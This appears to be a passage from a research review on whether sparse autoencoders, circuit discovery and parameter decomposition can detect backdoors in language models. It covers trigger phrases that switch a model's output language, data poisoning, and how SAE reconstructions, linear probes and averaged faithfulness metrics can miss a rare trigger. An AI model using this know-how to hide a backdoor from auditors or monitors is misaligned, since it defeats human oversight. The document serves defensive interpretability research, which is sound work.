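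The scores at 0.02% are also better than the frequency rule for ordinary concepts predicts. If the trigger appears once in each triggered example, its last token makes up about one token in 5 million, and a dictionary would need about 5 million live features under the rule. The largest of these dictionaries had 131,072. A backdoor may change the activations more than the name of a borough does, which would offset its rarity in the training loss. The feature may also be active on tokens after the trigger, which would make it less rare than the trigger.

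Each score in the table is the best from a set of SAEs that differ in size, sparsity and the part of the layer they cover. For the French trigger at layer 26, the best score rose from 0.30 to 0.87 with more triggered examples, but the median stayed at 0.13. So at least half of these SAEs had no selective feature for the trigger even after about 39,000 examples. At layer 15, the median rose from 0.32 to 1.00. Picking the best match from a large dictionary can also inflate an SAE's score. In its tests on images, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* found that matching scores rose with dictionary size even for untrained SAEs. Chance is very unlikely to produce an F1 near 1 on 100 million tokens, but the middling scores are harder to judge without a baseline from untrained SAEs.

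### When reconstruction removes the backdoor

An SAE may have a feature that detects the trigger but still lose the information the model needs to act on it. To check this, Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, had the model continue 100 triggered prompts, and used a language-identification program to count how many continuations were in the target language. Without an SAE, the triggers work up to 99% of the time.

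Reconstructions from two SAEs, trained on the layer 15 residual stream without triggered examples, cut the backdoor's success rate to 16% for French and 0% for German, even with no features removed. Yet both SAEs contained features for the target language. Adding one feature's direction to the activations on ordinary English prompts made the model continue in French 91% of the time, and adding another's made it continue in German 93% of the time. The SAEs had evidently learned from ordinary text how the model represents French and German output, but their reconstructions lost what connects the trigger to that output. An auditor who studied the model only through these reconstructions would have seen little or no sign of the backdoor.

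It is tempting to blame the missing examples, but some SAEs trained with 1% triggered data had the same problem. All four SAEs below cover the residual stream at layer 15, and each had a feature that detected both triggers with an F1 of at least 0.997:

| Dictionary size | Target number of active features per token | French after reconstruction | German after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 82% | 92% |
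| 131,072 | 1 | 89% | 92% |
| 32,768 | 5 | 0% | 11% |
| 131,072 | 5 | 0% | 33% |

So coverage of the trigger was not enough to preserve the backdoor. The sparsity penalty doesn't obviously explain the loss either, since only the sparser SAEs kept the language switch. The features in the less sparse SAEs may represent the trigger's words but not the instruction to change language. Steering with those features produced French on only 1% of ordinary prompts, which fits this explanation. But the figure was only 4% for the larger of the two sparser SAEs, which kept the switch, so steering doesn't settle the question.

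These SAEs are also unusually sparse, with only one to five active features. Templeton and colleagues report an average of fewer than 300 per token, and the GPT-2 SAE in the description-length calculation had 65. One to five features can give only a rough picture of most activations, so a rate of 0% could mean that the model went back to normal English or that the reconstruction damaged its text in general. A useful control would measure how often the same reconstruction stops the model from writing French when a user asks for a translation. If it breaks ordinary translation just as often, the loss isn't specific to the backdoor.

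### Features that detect and features that control

Antoun and colleagues distinguish detectors, which are features with a high F1, from causal handles, which are features that stop the language switch when ablated or cause one when added to ordinary prompts. They count an ablation only if the model still switches language on at least half of the triggered prompts after SAE reconstruction alone. Otherwise, they would attribute to the ablation damage that the SAE had already done.

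With 1% triggered data, JumpReLU SAEs on the attention and MLP outputs at layer 15 had perfect detectors of the trigger, but these had little effect on the model's behaviour. Ablating them lowered the rate of language switching by at most 4 percentage points, and steering with them caused a switch on at most 2% of ordinary prompts. The signal may already be in the residual stream by layer 15, in which case removing what one layer adds would leave the rest in place. In the smaller of the sparser residual-stream SAEs, by contrast, ablating the best detectors cut French continuations from 82% to 3% and German ones from 92% to 0%. Steering with them produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts but never produced German, perhaps because German made up less than 1% of the model's training data.

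In that SAE, the same feature was the best detector for both triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. The larger SAE with the same sparsity also had a shared feature, plus a second one that detected only the German trigger. Sharing lets an SAE use fewer features, but it can hide a backdoor in a way the F1 scores don't reveal, because the ordinary text contained neither trigger. An auditor who discovered the French backdoor and labelled the feature accordingly might never look for the German one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two triggers shared at least one strong detector in 13 of the 27 layers that had any. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they shared none.

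Late in the network, a feature can track the behaviour without controlling it, because earlier layers have already determined the output language. At layer 31, the last one, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on triggered prompts. Its direction mostly promoted common French words. Ablating it and the two other candidate features didn't reduce French continuations, which rose from 71% to 77%.

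The summary figures can make a single SAE look better than it is, because the best detector, steering result and ablation may come from different SAEs. For instance, the 0.82 for French without triggered examples comes from an attention SAE, while the 91% steering rate comes from a residual-stream SAE whose reconstruction broke the backdoor. The researchers also report results for each SAE separately in their main comparison, and the residual-stream figures above are taken together from those results. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for picking the best of many runs.

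### How the trigger travels through the model

Two earlier studies of the same models help explain these results. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the backdoor uses its own components or those the model uses for ordinary French and German. They studied attention heads, the units within an attention layer that copy information between positions. They ran the model on a prompt with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average on prompts with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then repeated the experiment without triggers, using English text and text in the target language.

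Depending on the model and language, three to six of the ten most important heads for the trigger were also among the ten most important for the language. Chance would give almost no overlap. Mostly the same heads mattered for Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no backdoor, so the poisoning did not create them. Ablating the shared heads hurt German text with and without the trigger. It had almost no effect on French in the two larger models, which may have other ways to handle French because they were trained on so much of it.

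The payload, the behaviour that the trigger switches on, therefore needs few parts of its own. An explanation of how the model writes French will include most of the payload's parts whether or not it covers the backdoor. But it can leave out the link from three Latin words to those parts, a much smaller omission that is easier to miss. This may not hold for every backdoor, because Lasnier and colleagues studied only language switching and leave open whether harmful behaviours reuse existing components in the same way.

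Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced that link for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens at the position of the last one, and no head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The order of the tokens within each word matters, but the order of the words matters much less. Five of the six possible word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, worked 70% of the time. The signal then stays at the last token's position until the final layer, where the MLP turns it into a preference for French words. That MLP accounts for about 63% of the effect.

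In between, the signal doesn't look like French. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, at each layer to tell French from English by the activations. The probes classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer. But they classified triggered prompts as English from layer 17 to layer 26, even though replacing the activations at the last trigger position in any layer stopped the switch. A monitor that checks these layers for French before the model writes any would therefore miss the trigger.

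Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's direction for French, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the signal is present. They trained the probes on only 30 pairs of sentences. They also found that the French direction was poorly defined from layer 16 to layer 29, so the signal had no stable direction to be orthogonal to in those layers.

This route suggests two reasons why detection is much harder at layer 26 than at layer 15. The signal may be fainter relative to everything else in the activations, so an SAE needs more examples before a feature for it is worth learning. Or the model may have changed the signal into a form that ordinary text also produces. Some of this may happen in attention at layer 17, which accounts for about 22% of the effect, with a wide margin of error. The feature for common French words shows that the change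 is complete by layer 31.

The reconstructions support the second explanation. When the best SAEs trained without triggered examples reconstructed layer 26's activations, the model still switched to French on 75% of triggered prompts and to German on 92%. Ablating features then cut both rates to 39%. So these SAEs preserved most of the signal using features learned from ordinary text, none of them specific to the trigger. At layer 15, by contrast, some SAEs had good detectors, but the reconstructions from others destroyed the backdoor. A detection score therefore doesn't prove whether an SAE has kept the trigger's signal. Nobody has yet measured the signal's strength at both layers, which would show how much the first explanation contributes.

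### SAEs that captured backdoors

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, had more success with SAEs. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on poisoned data for classifying news articles, judging the sentiment of film reviews and responding to safety-related prompts. The triggers were a rare token, a phrase or a writing style. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples of one class and labels them as another. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds it only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct and the poisoning is harder to spot.

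The researchers tested a clean and a poisoned model, each with and without the trigger in the input, and measured the margin by which the model preferred the attacker's label to the original one. In three dirty-label attacks on Google's Gemma 2 model, the trigger alone raised the margin by less than 1, and poisoning alone raised it by at most 2.9. Together they raised it by 15 to 27, and at least 86.6% of this rise came from the interaction between them rather than from either alone.

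The researchers then looked for the SAE features behind the rise. They multiplied each feature's strength by how much its direction favours the attacker's label, and selected about sixty features for which this product changed most. Four types emerged, depending on the conditions in which a feature was active. The table gives the average strength of one example of each type, and how common the type was across all models and datasets:

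| Type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Share in dirty-label attacks | Share in clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 47.0% | 20.8% |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 19.3% | 45.9% |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8.3% | 12.3% |

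Dirty-label backdoors relied mostly on interaction features, which barely activate until the poisoned model receives the trigger, while clean-label backdoors relied mostly on mixed features, which the model also uses for ordinary text. Clean-label backdoors are harder to recognise by inspecting features, because a mixed feature has a sensible label and activates on many ordinary texts.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether such features cause the behaviour by clamping suspicious ones, or setting them to the strength they have in a reference model. Before clamping, the attacks mostly worked more than 90% of the time. Clamping cut the success rate in every setting, to 15.4% or less when the reference was a clean fine-tuned model and to 28.2% or less when it was the original base model. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. The paper has some inconsistencies (for one attack on Gemma, the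 success rate before clamping is 93.8% in one table and 73.8% in another), but they are small compared with the effect.

The Gemma results are surprising because the SAE can't have learned from these backdoors. It came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google released in 2024 for the ordinary Gemma 2 models, two years before this study. The result is probably due to how the researchers chose features. They looked for features that favour the attacker's label, and a label such as "sports" is a common concept that any large dictionary should cover. If the averages in the table come from articles on other topics, a sports feature would be inactive in three of the four conditions and become active when the trigger makes the poisoned model treat an article as sports news. It would count as an interaction feature without representing the trigger. The French features in the Gaperon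 SAEs are similar, since they also came from ordinary text and could produce the payload.

Clamping also differs from the Gaperon test in how it treats reconstruction error. Zeng and colleagues added the error back after changing the features, so anything the SAE had failed to represent still reached the later layers. Enough of the backdoor's effect passed through the features that clamping them stopped most attacks, but this doesn't show that the SAE could reproduce the whole signal.

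Most importantly, the analysts had the trigger. They used it and the target label to classify the features. For clamping they assumed less, ranking features by the difference between their average strength on the inputs to be protected and on a small clean set. This works only if enough of the inputs to be protected contain the trigger. The strength of the interaction feature in the table rises from about 0.4 to 14.1 when the trigger is present. If half the inputs are triggered, its average rises by about 7, which is easy to notice, but if one in 10,000 is triggered, it rises by about 0.001, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between samples. The study is good evidence that an SAE's features can help block a backdoor once someone has triggered inputs, but it doesn't test whether they can reveal a rare one.

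### What the reconstruction error contains

A more accurate SAE could still miss the trigger's signal, although it would leave less room for such an error. The larger Gaperon model has a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. If its activations are scaled so that their average squared length is also 4,096, an SAE that explains 99.9% of the variance has an average squared error of about 4.1 per token. If the trigger adds a signal of strength 2 in a single direction, the signal's squared length is 4, so the SAE could delete it completely and still explain 99.9% of the variance, even on the triggered tokens.

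Such a small signal can still determine what the model writes. If the last layer raises the scores of French words by 5 for each unit of strength in this direction, the signal raises them by 10 and multiplies their odds against English words by about 22,000. A rare signal could be far stronger without much affecting the share of variance explained. An SAE that lost the entire activation on one token in 1,000 and reproduced all the others exactly would still explain 99.9% of the variance.

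Real SAEs of large models have often explained much less than this. Those for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% in the error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear formula based on the activations predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size from token to token, and 15% to 72% of the variation in the error itself, depending on the SAE, so the error is not purely random noise. Larger SAEs mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

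At the middle layers Engels and colleagues examined, the part of the error that the formula could predict shrank as dictionaries grew with sparsity fixed, while the rest stayed about the same size. They infer that the predictable part contains most of the features an SAE has not yet learned. When they trained new SAEs on each part separately, the SAE trained on the predictable part had a smaller error (54% of the variance unexplained, against 59%) and its features were slightly easier to interpret. So a larger dictionary should recover some of the missing features, but it may never recover the rest of what is missing.

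A trigger's signal could be in either part. If it is a single direction like an ordinary feature, it probably belongs to the predictable part, and a larger SAE could learn it from enough triggered examples. The measurements can't confirm this, because they are averages over about 247,000 tokens of ordinary text, which would probably contain no example of a one-in-a-million trigger.

Engels and colleagues also added each part of the error back to the reconstruction separately, and each improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The same experiment on triggered Gaperon prompts would be more informative. If adding back the predictable part restores the switch to French, a larger dictionary trained on triggered examples has a good chance of capturing the signal. If only the other part restores it, a larger dictionary is unlikely to help.

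## Can a circuit pass its faithfulness tests and still omit the trigger's path?

Researchers can test a circuit more directly than an SAE. They ablate everything outside the circuit, run the model on prompts from the task, and check whether its answers stay the same. This test reveals a path missing from the circuit only if at least one prompt uses that path and ablating it noticeably changes the faithfulness score.

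### How researchers find a circuit

The most studied example is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers generate thousands of such prompts by filling about 15 sentence templates with different names, places and objects. They pair each prompt with a corrupted one that has three different names, which removes the cue of the repeated name.

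They then treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge means that a later node reads what an earlier one added to the residual stream. To score an edge, researchers replace its signal with the one from the corrupted prompt and measure how much the output changes. Faster methods estimate this change from gradients. The aim is to find a small circuit. The usual approach, described in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), is to average each edge's score over all prompts and keep the edges whose averages are furthest from zero. ACDC, a method from 2023, instead goes through the edges one at a time and deletes an edge if doing so raises the average error by less than a set threshold.

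To test a finished circuit for faithfulness, researchers replace the signals outside it with zeros, with averages over many prompts, or with signals from corrupted prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that this choice affects which edges belong in the circuit. Zeros remove all of a component's information, while the other two replacements remove only what varies between prompts. In a tiny model with a known program, one edge carried only token positions, which are the same in every prompt. The circuit needed this edge when the replacements were zeros, but not when they came from other prompts.

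A circuit could omit a trigger's path in the same way. If both the original and the corrupted prompt contain the trigger, the path carries much the same signal in both, so replacing one signal with the other changes little. To find the path, researchers need pairs in which only one prompt contains the trigger, such as the real and fake Latin phrases that Lasnier and colleagues used on Gaperon.

### Two ways to average faithfulness

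For IOI, researchers usually compare logit differences. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities. Let m(x) be the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong name in the full model on prompt x, and c(x) the same difference when only the circuit is running. Faithfulness over a dataset can then be the ratio of averages,

mean of c(x) / mean of m(x)

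or the average of ratios,

mean of [c(x) / m(x)]

The ratio of averages and the average of ratios can both hide errors that cancel out. If m is 4 on two prompts and c is 0 on one and 8 on the other, both formulas give 100%, although the circuit is badly wrong on each prompt. The ratio of averages also gives little weight to prompts on which the model barely favours either name, while the average of ratios can give them far too much. With m = 0.01 and c = 1, a single prompt scores 10,000%, enough to hide what happens on a hundred others.

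The original IOI paper reported 87% faithfulness, calculated as a ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures with the average of ratios. Across individual prompts, the upper and lower quartiles were up to 50 percentage points apart, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Because the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, Miller and colleagues recommended reporting the worst case as well.

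### One triggered prompt in a thousand

Suppose that a model answers questions about capital cities through a common path, which adds 4 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer. A second path does nothing on ordinary prompts but adds −10 when the trigger is present. The difference is then −6, and the model gives the wrong answer. A circuit that contains all of the common path and none of the trigger path has a difference of 4 on every prompt. If the right and wrong cities are the only possible answers, it scores as follows on 1,000 prompts:

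| Measure | No triggered prompts | One triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of averages | 100% | 100.25% |
| Average of ratios | 100% | 99.83% |
| Same answer as the model | 100% | 99.9% |
| Average KL divergence | 0 | 0.004 nats |
| Ratio on the worst prompt | 100% | −67% |
| KL divergence on the worst prompt | 0 | 4 nats |

KL divergence measures how far the circuit's probabilities are from the model's. Only the worst-case measures reveal the missing path, because one triggered prompt hardly changes any of the averages. That prompt pushes the ratio of averages slightly above 100%, which few people would read as a sign that something is missing.

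The search for the circuit has the same weakness. With one triggered prompt, the trigger path's average effect on the logit difference is 0.01, so it ranks below any edge that contributes 0.02 on every prompt. Whether ACDC keeps the path depends on the threshold. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran ACDC on two tasks with thresholds of 0.003, 0.005 and 0.02. Deleting the trigger path raises the average KL divergence by 0.004, so ACDC would keep the path at the lowest threshold and delete it at the other two. If only one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, ACDC would delete the path at all three thresholds, and if none did, at any threshold above zero.

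### Searching for the worst case

The first systematic search for such failures was by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They took three published circuits and ran each on a million pairs of original and corrupted prompts. Besides IOI, the tasks were completing a year range with a later year ("greater-than") and naming the next argument in the documentation of a Python function ("docstring"). The table gives the KL divergence in nats when they paired the prompts as the original studies had done:

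| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The greater-than circuit did well even on its worst prompts, but the IOI circuit failed on ordinary-looking sentences. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives away a necklace. The model correctly names Stephen as the recipient, while the circuit names Jacob.

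Kisses and necklaces were common among the worst IOI prompts, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in normal contexts but activate when romantic items appear. Romantic items would then be a kind of natural trigger. The evidence is suggestive at best, since basketballs appeared in four of the ten worst pairs in their main run, where any corrupted prompt could be paired with any original. For docstring, seven of the ten worst pairs in that run shared the same corrupted prompt, so those failures may have come more from the replacement signals than from the original prompts.

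These cases are also much more common than a typical backdoor trigger. The dataset had only eight objects, so about one prompt in eight involved a kiss. Rarer cases require many more samples. By the paper's formula, it takes about 31,000 independent samples to be 99.9% sure of an upper bound on the 99.9th percentile, and that bound still allows an error of any size on one prompt in a thousand.

In small models, a circuit's faithfulness can be proved instead of tested on samples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for circuits in image classifiers by deleting components one at a time as long as the circuit stayed faithful. One version checked faithfulness on sampled images. The other used a verification program to prove that the circuit stayed within a set tolerance of the model on every possible image in a small neighbourhood of the samples.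 Depending on the dataset, 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits from the first version stayed within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhood. All the circuits from the second version did, and they were 2% to 26% larger on average.

A stricter test made the circuits far more reliable and only slightly larger, although on one dataset the search took about 50 minutes per circuit instead of a fraction of a second. Both versions of the search deleted as many components as their test allowed, so the preference for small circuits can't explain the difference in reliability. But the guarantee covers only slightly altered versions of known images. It wouldn't cover a much larger change, such as a sticker on a road sign or a phrase at the start of a prompt.

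### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

A model's own mistakes are the closest thing in ordinary data to a backdoor inside a task, because they are rare and something in the prompt triggers them. GPT-2 gave the wrong name on 884 of the 100,000 IOI prompts that Zhang and colleagues tested. The published circuit of 26 attention heads had a faithfulness of 0.956. It gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. Because mistakes are so rare, the circuit still agreed with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts. Circuits from three automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the mistakes.

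To find the missing parts, the researchers then added attention heads at particular positions in the prompt, 63 additions in all, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts. It reproduced 75.1% of the model's mistakes, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Circuits with random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes. The larger circuit matched 137 more of the model's mistakes but 106 fewer of its correct answers, a net gain of 31 prompts, or 0.12 percentage points of overall agreement. A rule that weighs size against average agreement would be unlikely to favour the larger circuit for that gain.

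Many of these mistakes depended on the object in the sentence, which should have no bearing on who receives it. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads read from the object's position, for instance "bone", with the corresponding information for "snack". The circuit then gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. The added heads worked largely through heads already in the published circuit. When the researchers fed the altered signal into the published circuit's name-copying heads, that circuit made the same mistake as the model on 120 of the 137 prompts. In Gaperon's backdoor, the trigger similarly acts through components that the model also uses for ordinary text.

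Rarity only partly explains why circuits fail to reproduce a model's mistakes. When the researchers gave mistakes half the weight in ACDC's search, the circuits reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Google's Gemma 2 got 38.4% of the discovery examples wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

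Mistakes also tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. Comparing them with equally close correct answers narrowed several of the gaps on science questions, but gaps remained for every IOI circuit. A working backdoor succeeds on nearly every triggered prompt, so it is rarely a close call. A circuit may therefore capture it more easily than these mistakes once the dataset contains enough triggered prompts.

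### Does a higher score mean a better circuit?

If a trigger's path barely changes the average, other influences on the score will decide which circuit researchers choose. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how large these influences can be. They ran four discovery methods on four language-model tasks and compared pairs of same-sized circuits from the same method. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts.

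They argue that ablation changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. The remaining components receive signals from other prompts, and one circuit may work better with these signals than another, even if it is no closer to what the model normally does. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking for 96 pairs, with at most 50 attempts per pair, counting only corrections that also held on new prompts.

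Choosing the wrong circuit lost about 1 to 2 percentage points on average. Each of the 100 test prompts was run with three corrupted prompts, so a one-point difference is three runs out of 300, and chance probably explains some of the misrankings. But a trigger that appears in one prompt in a thousand changes agreement by only 0.1 points, so even a one-point difference from another source would outweigh the benefit of including the trigger's path.

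### Are the worst scores just small denominators?

Wu and colleagues defend the averages, arguing that most of the extreme scores on single prompts come from dividing by a number close to zero. On one prompt about subject–verb agreement, the relative error was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges and rose to about 80 when they added more edges, which makes little sense if the score measures what the circuit is missing. The worst scores were mostly on prompts where the model barely favoured one answer over the other. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts than on others. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend the ratio of averages, which penalises errors on such prompts less.

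This explains the outliers of tens of thousands of percent well. It doesn't affect the results of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, because KL divergence involves no such division, or the results of Zhang and colleagues, because they counted matching answers. It also doesn't excuse missing a backdoor that reverses the answer, since the model then strongly favours the wrong one. In the example about capital cities, the denominator on the triggered prompt is −6, which is further from zero than the usual 4.

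The argument would be misleading for a trigger that only makes the model unsure. Suppose the trigger path adds −3.9 instead of −10. The model's logit difference is then 0.1 and the circuit's is still 4, so the ratio is 4,000%. The denominator is small because the omitted path has cancelled most of the common one, so the extreme ratio reflects a real omission, even though it looks like an artefact. The ratio of averages over 1,000 prompts would be 100.1%. Subtracting the model's logit difference from the circuit's gives 3.9, which would reveal the omitted path, so this gap is worth checking before dismissing an extreme ratio.

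### What a circuit for one task promises

Another defence is that a circuit is meant to explain only one task. The IOI circuit doesn't explain how GPT-2 writes code, but that doesn't make it wrong. Likewise, if a trigger takes the prompt outside the task, a circuit that omits the trigger's path isn't wrong, but it provides no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor.

The defence is weaker when the trigger can occur inside the task. Adding "Quartz ledger:" before a question about the capital of Peru does not change the question's topic, and a sentence about giving someone a bone fits the IOI template as well as one about a snack. Researchers could define the task as only the prompts their templates can generate. The claim about the circuit would then be safe, but it would cover very little of what people type into a model.

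Wu and colleagues found that even ordinary rewording can change the circuit found for a task. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. When they used the circuit from one prompt on a prompt with a different template, the model's preference for the correct verb form fell from 0.12 to −0.22, so it favoured the wrong form. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because there are endless ways to phrase the task.

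They also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. By this definition, a triggered prompt belongs to a different task, so the original circuit can't be wrong about it. This is consistent, but an auditor could no longer tell from a prompt's wording whether the circuit applies to it, which is what the auditor needs to find out when the trigger is unknown.

### When several circuits fit equally well

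Hadad and colleagues give a small example in which several circuits explain the same network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six nodes:

- v₁ equals x₂
- v₂ and v₃ both equal x₁
- v₄ and v₅ are both 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1
- v₆ is always 0

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of nodes are 1. The nodes v₂ to v₅ cancel out, so the output always equals x₂. A circuit with only v₁ and a circuit with only v₂ and v₄ both give this output on all four possible inputs, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them. Someone who prefers the smallest circuit would choose the one with only v₁.

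Deleting nodes one at a time from the full network gives a different result. Removing any one of the first five nodes changes the output for some input, so the search deletes v₆ and then stops. Suppose v₆ instead copies a third input, the trigger, which is 0 in every test. The tests can't reveal this change, so the search again deletes v₆ and nothing else. It keeps four redundant nodes and removes the trigger's only path.

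Someone who doesn't know the trigger could still discover that v₆ matters by setting it to 1 by hand, which would change the output. The usual replacement signals wouldn't reveal this, because they come from ordinary prompts, on which v₆ is always 0. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can differ arbitrarily on new data, so choosing between them depends on assumptions that researchers rarely check, such as a preference for the smaller circuit.

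Real language models also have several circuits for one behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task where the model repeats a sequence of tokens from earlier in the prompt. They ran ACDC on five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits had different edges, but circuits found with one group of tokens also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Two circuits that share few edges therefore don't necessarily work differently. This weakens one of Wu and colleagues' arguments about templates, but not their test of one prompt's circuit on another.

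Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. This removes edges found by chance, but it would also remove a trigger's path if only a minority of the runs included prompts with the trigger.

Their method can find a second mechanism when the data include it. To check this, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to ignore the prompt and answer from memory after another. They first confirmed that six models used different components for the two rules. In those models, the method found different circuits, which also behaved differently. The second cue acts much like a trigger, except that the researchers knew about it and included it in their prompts.

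Even a triggered prompt may not expose the omission if the test keeps more of the model than the circuit lists. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, not only the edges the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If the trigger's path runs along one of the extra edges, the circuit will reproduce the backdoor in the test even though the published explanation omits that edge.

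## Does accounting for every weight prevent the omission?

SAEs and circuits can leave out a mechanism because neither has to account for the whole model. Whatever an SAE misses ends up in its reconstruction error, and a circuit includes only some of the model's parts. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. If the sum is complete, the components must include a backdoor's weights.

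### Splitting a model's weights

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by one or more weight matrices, which are grids of numbers set by training. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simpler ones. The simplest kind, a rank-one matrix, reads one direction v in its input and writes one direction u to its output, so it turns an input x into (v · x)u. A weight matrix W is then

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

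One of these pieces might read a direction that represents Michael Jordan and write one that represents basketball. Researchers can split a matrix this way in infinitely many ways, so they need a rule for choosing between the splits. They usually prefer one in which the model needs as few pieces as possible on any one input.

*Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an introduction to the method, compares it to finding out how a bicycle works. You put the bicycle through every situation it would encounter, remove the parts one at a time, and see which removals matter. Parts that matter in the same situations belong to the same mechanism. For a neural network, the situations come from its training data. The method could fail if those situations are too limited, just as a bicycle's reflector would seem useless if every test took place in daylight.

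The first version was Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). Its components should add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed to reproduce the model's behaviour on its training distribution. For each batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then trains the most important components to reproduce the output without the others.

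Braun and colleagues derive these aims from the minimum description length principle. Their description of what the model does on one input takes

Σ (α · r + log₂ C) bits

where the sum covers only the components in use. C is the total number of components, r is a component's rank (the number of rank-one pieces it contains), and α is the number of bits for each piece's contribution. A component that is never in use therefore adds nothing to the sum, however large its weights are.

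APD worked only on toy models. Each component could be as large as the whole network, so a hundred components took up to a hundred times the memory, and the results depended heavily on guessing how many components an input needs. In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a cheaper method, SPD, which uses only rank-one pieces. It also replaces the gradient estimates with small networks that learn to predict how far each piece can be ablated on a given input, and tests the predictions with random ablations. (The papers call a rank-one piece a subcomponent, because several can form one component. The distinction rarely matters here, so "component" covers both.)

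One toy model in the SPD paper compresses five inputs into two numbers and then recovers them. Usually only one input is present at a time, so only one of the five columns of the first weight matrix matters. Given 20 components, SPD used one for each column, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

### The four requirements of VPD

The current version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is the first to work on a whole language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The paper decomposes all 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, but leaves out the tables that convert tokens to and from activations.

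A separate network gives each component a causal importance between 0 and 1 at every token position. An importance of 0 means that the component can be ablated there, wholly or partly, without changing the output. An importance of 1 means that it can't be ablated at all. VPD has four requirements and trains the components with five losses:

| Requirement | Meaning | How VPD encourages it |
|---|---|---|
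| Parameter-faithful | The components add up to the model's weights | A leftover term for any difference, and a loss on the size of that term |
| Minimal | Few components are important on any input | A loss on total causal importance |
| Mechanistically faithful | Any subset that includes the important components gives the same output | Two reconstruction losses, one with random ablations and one with adversarial ablations |
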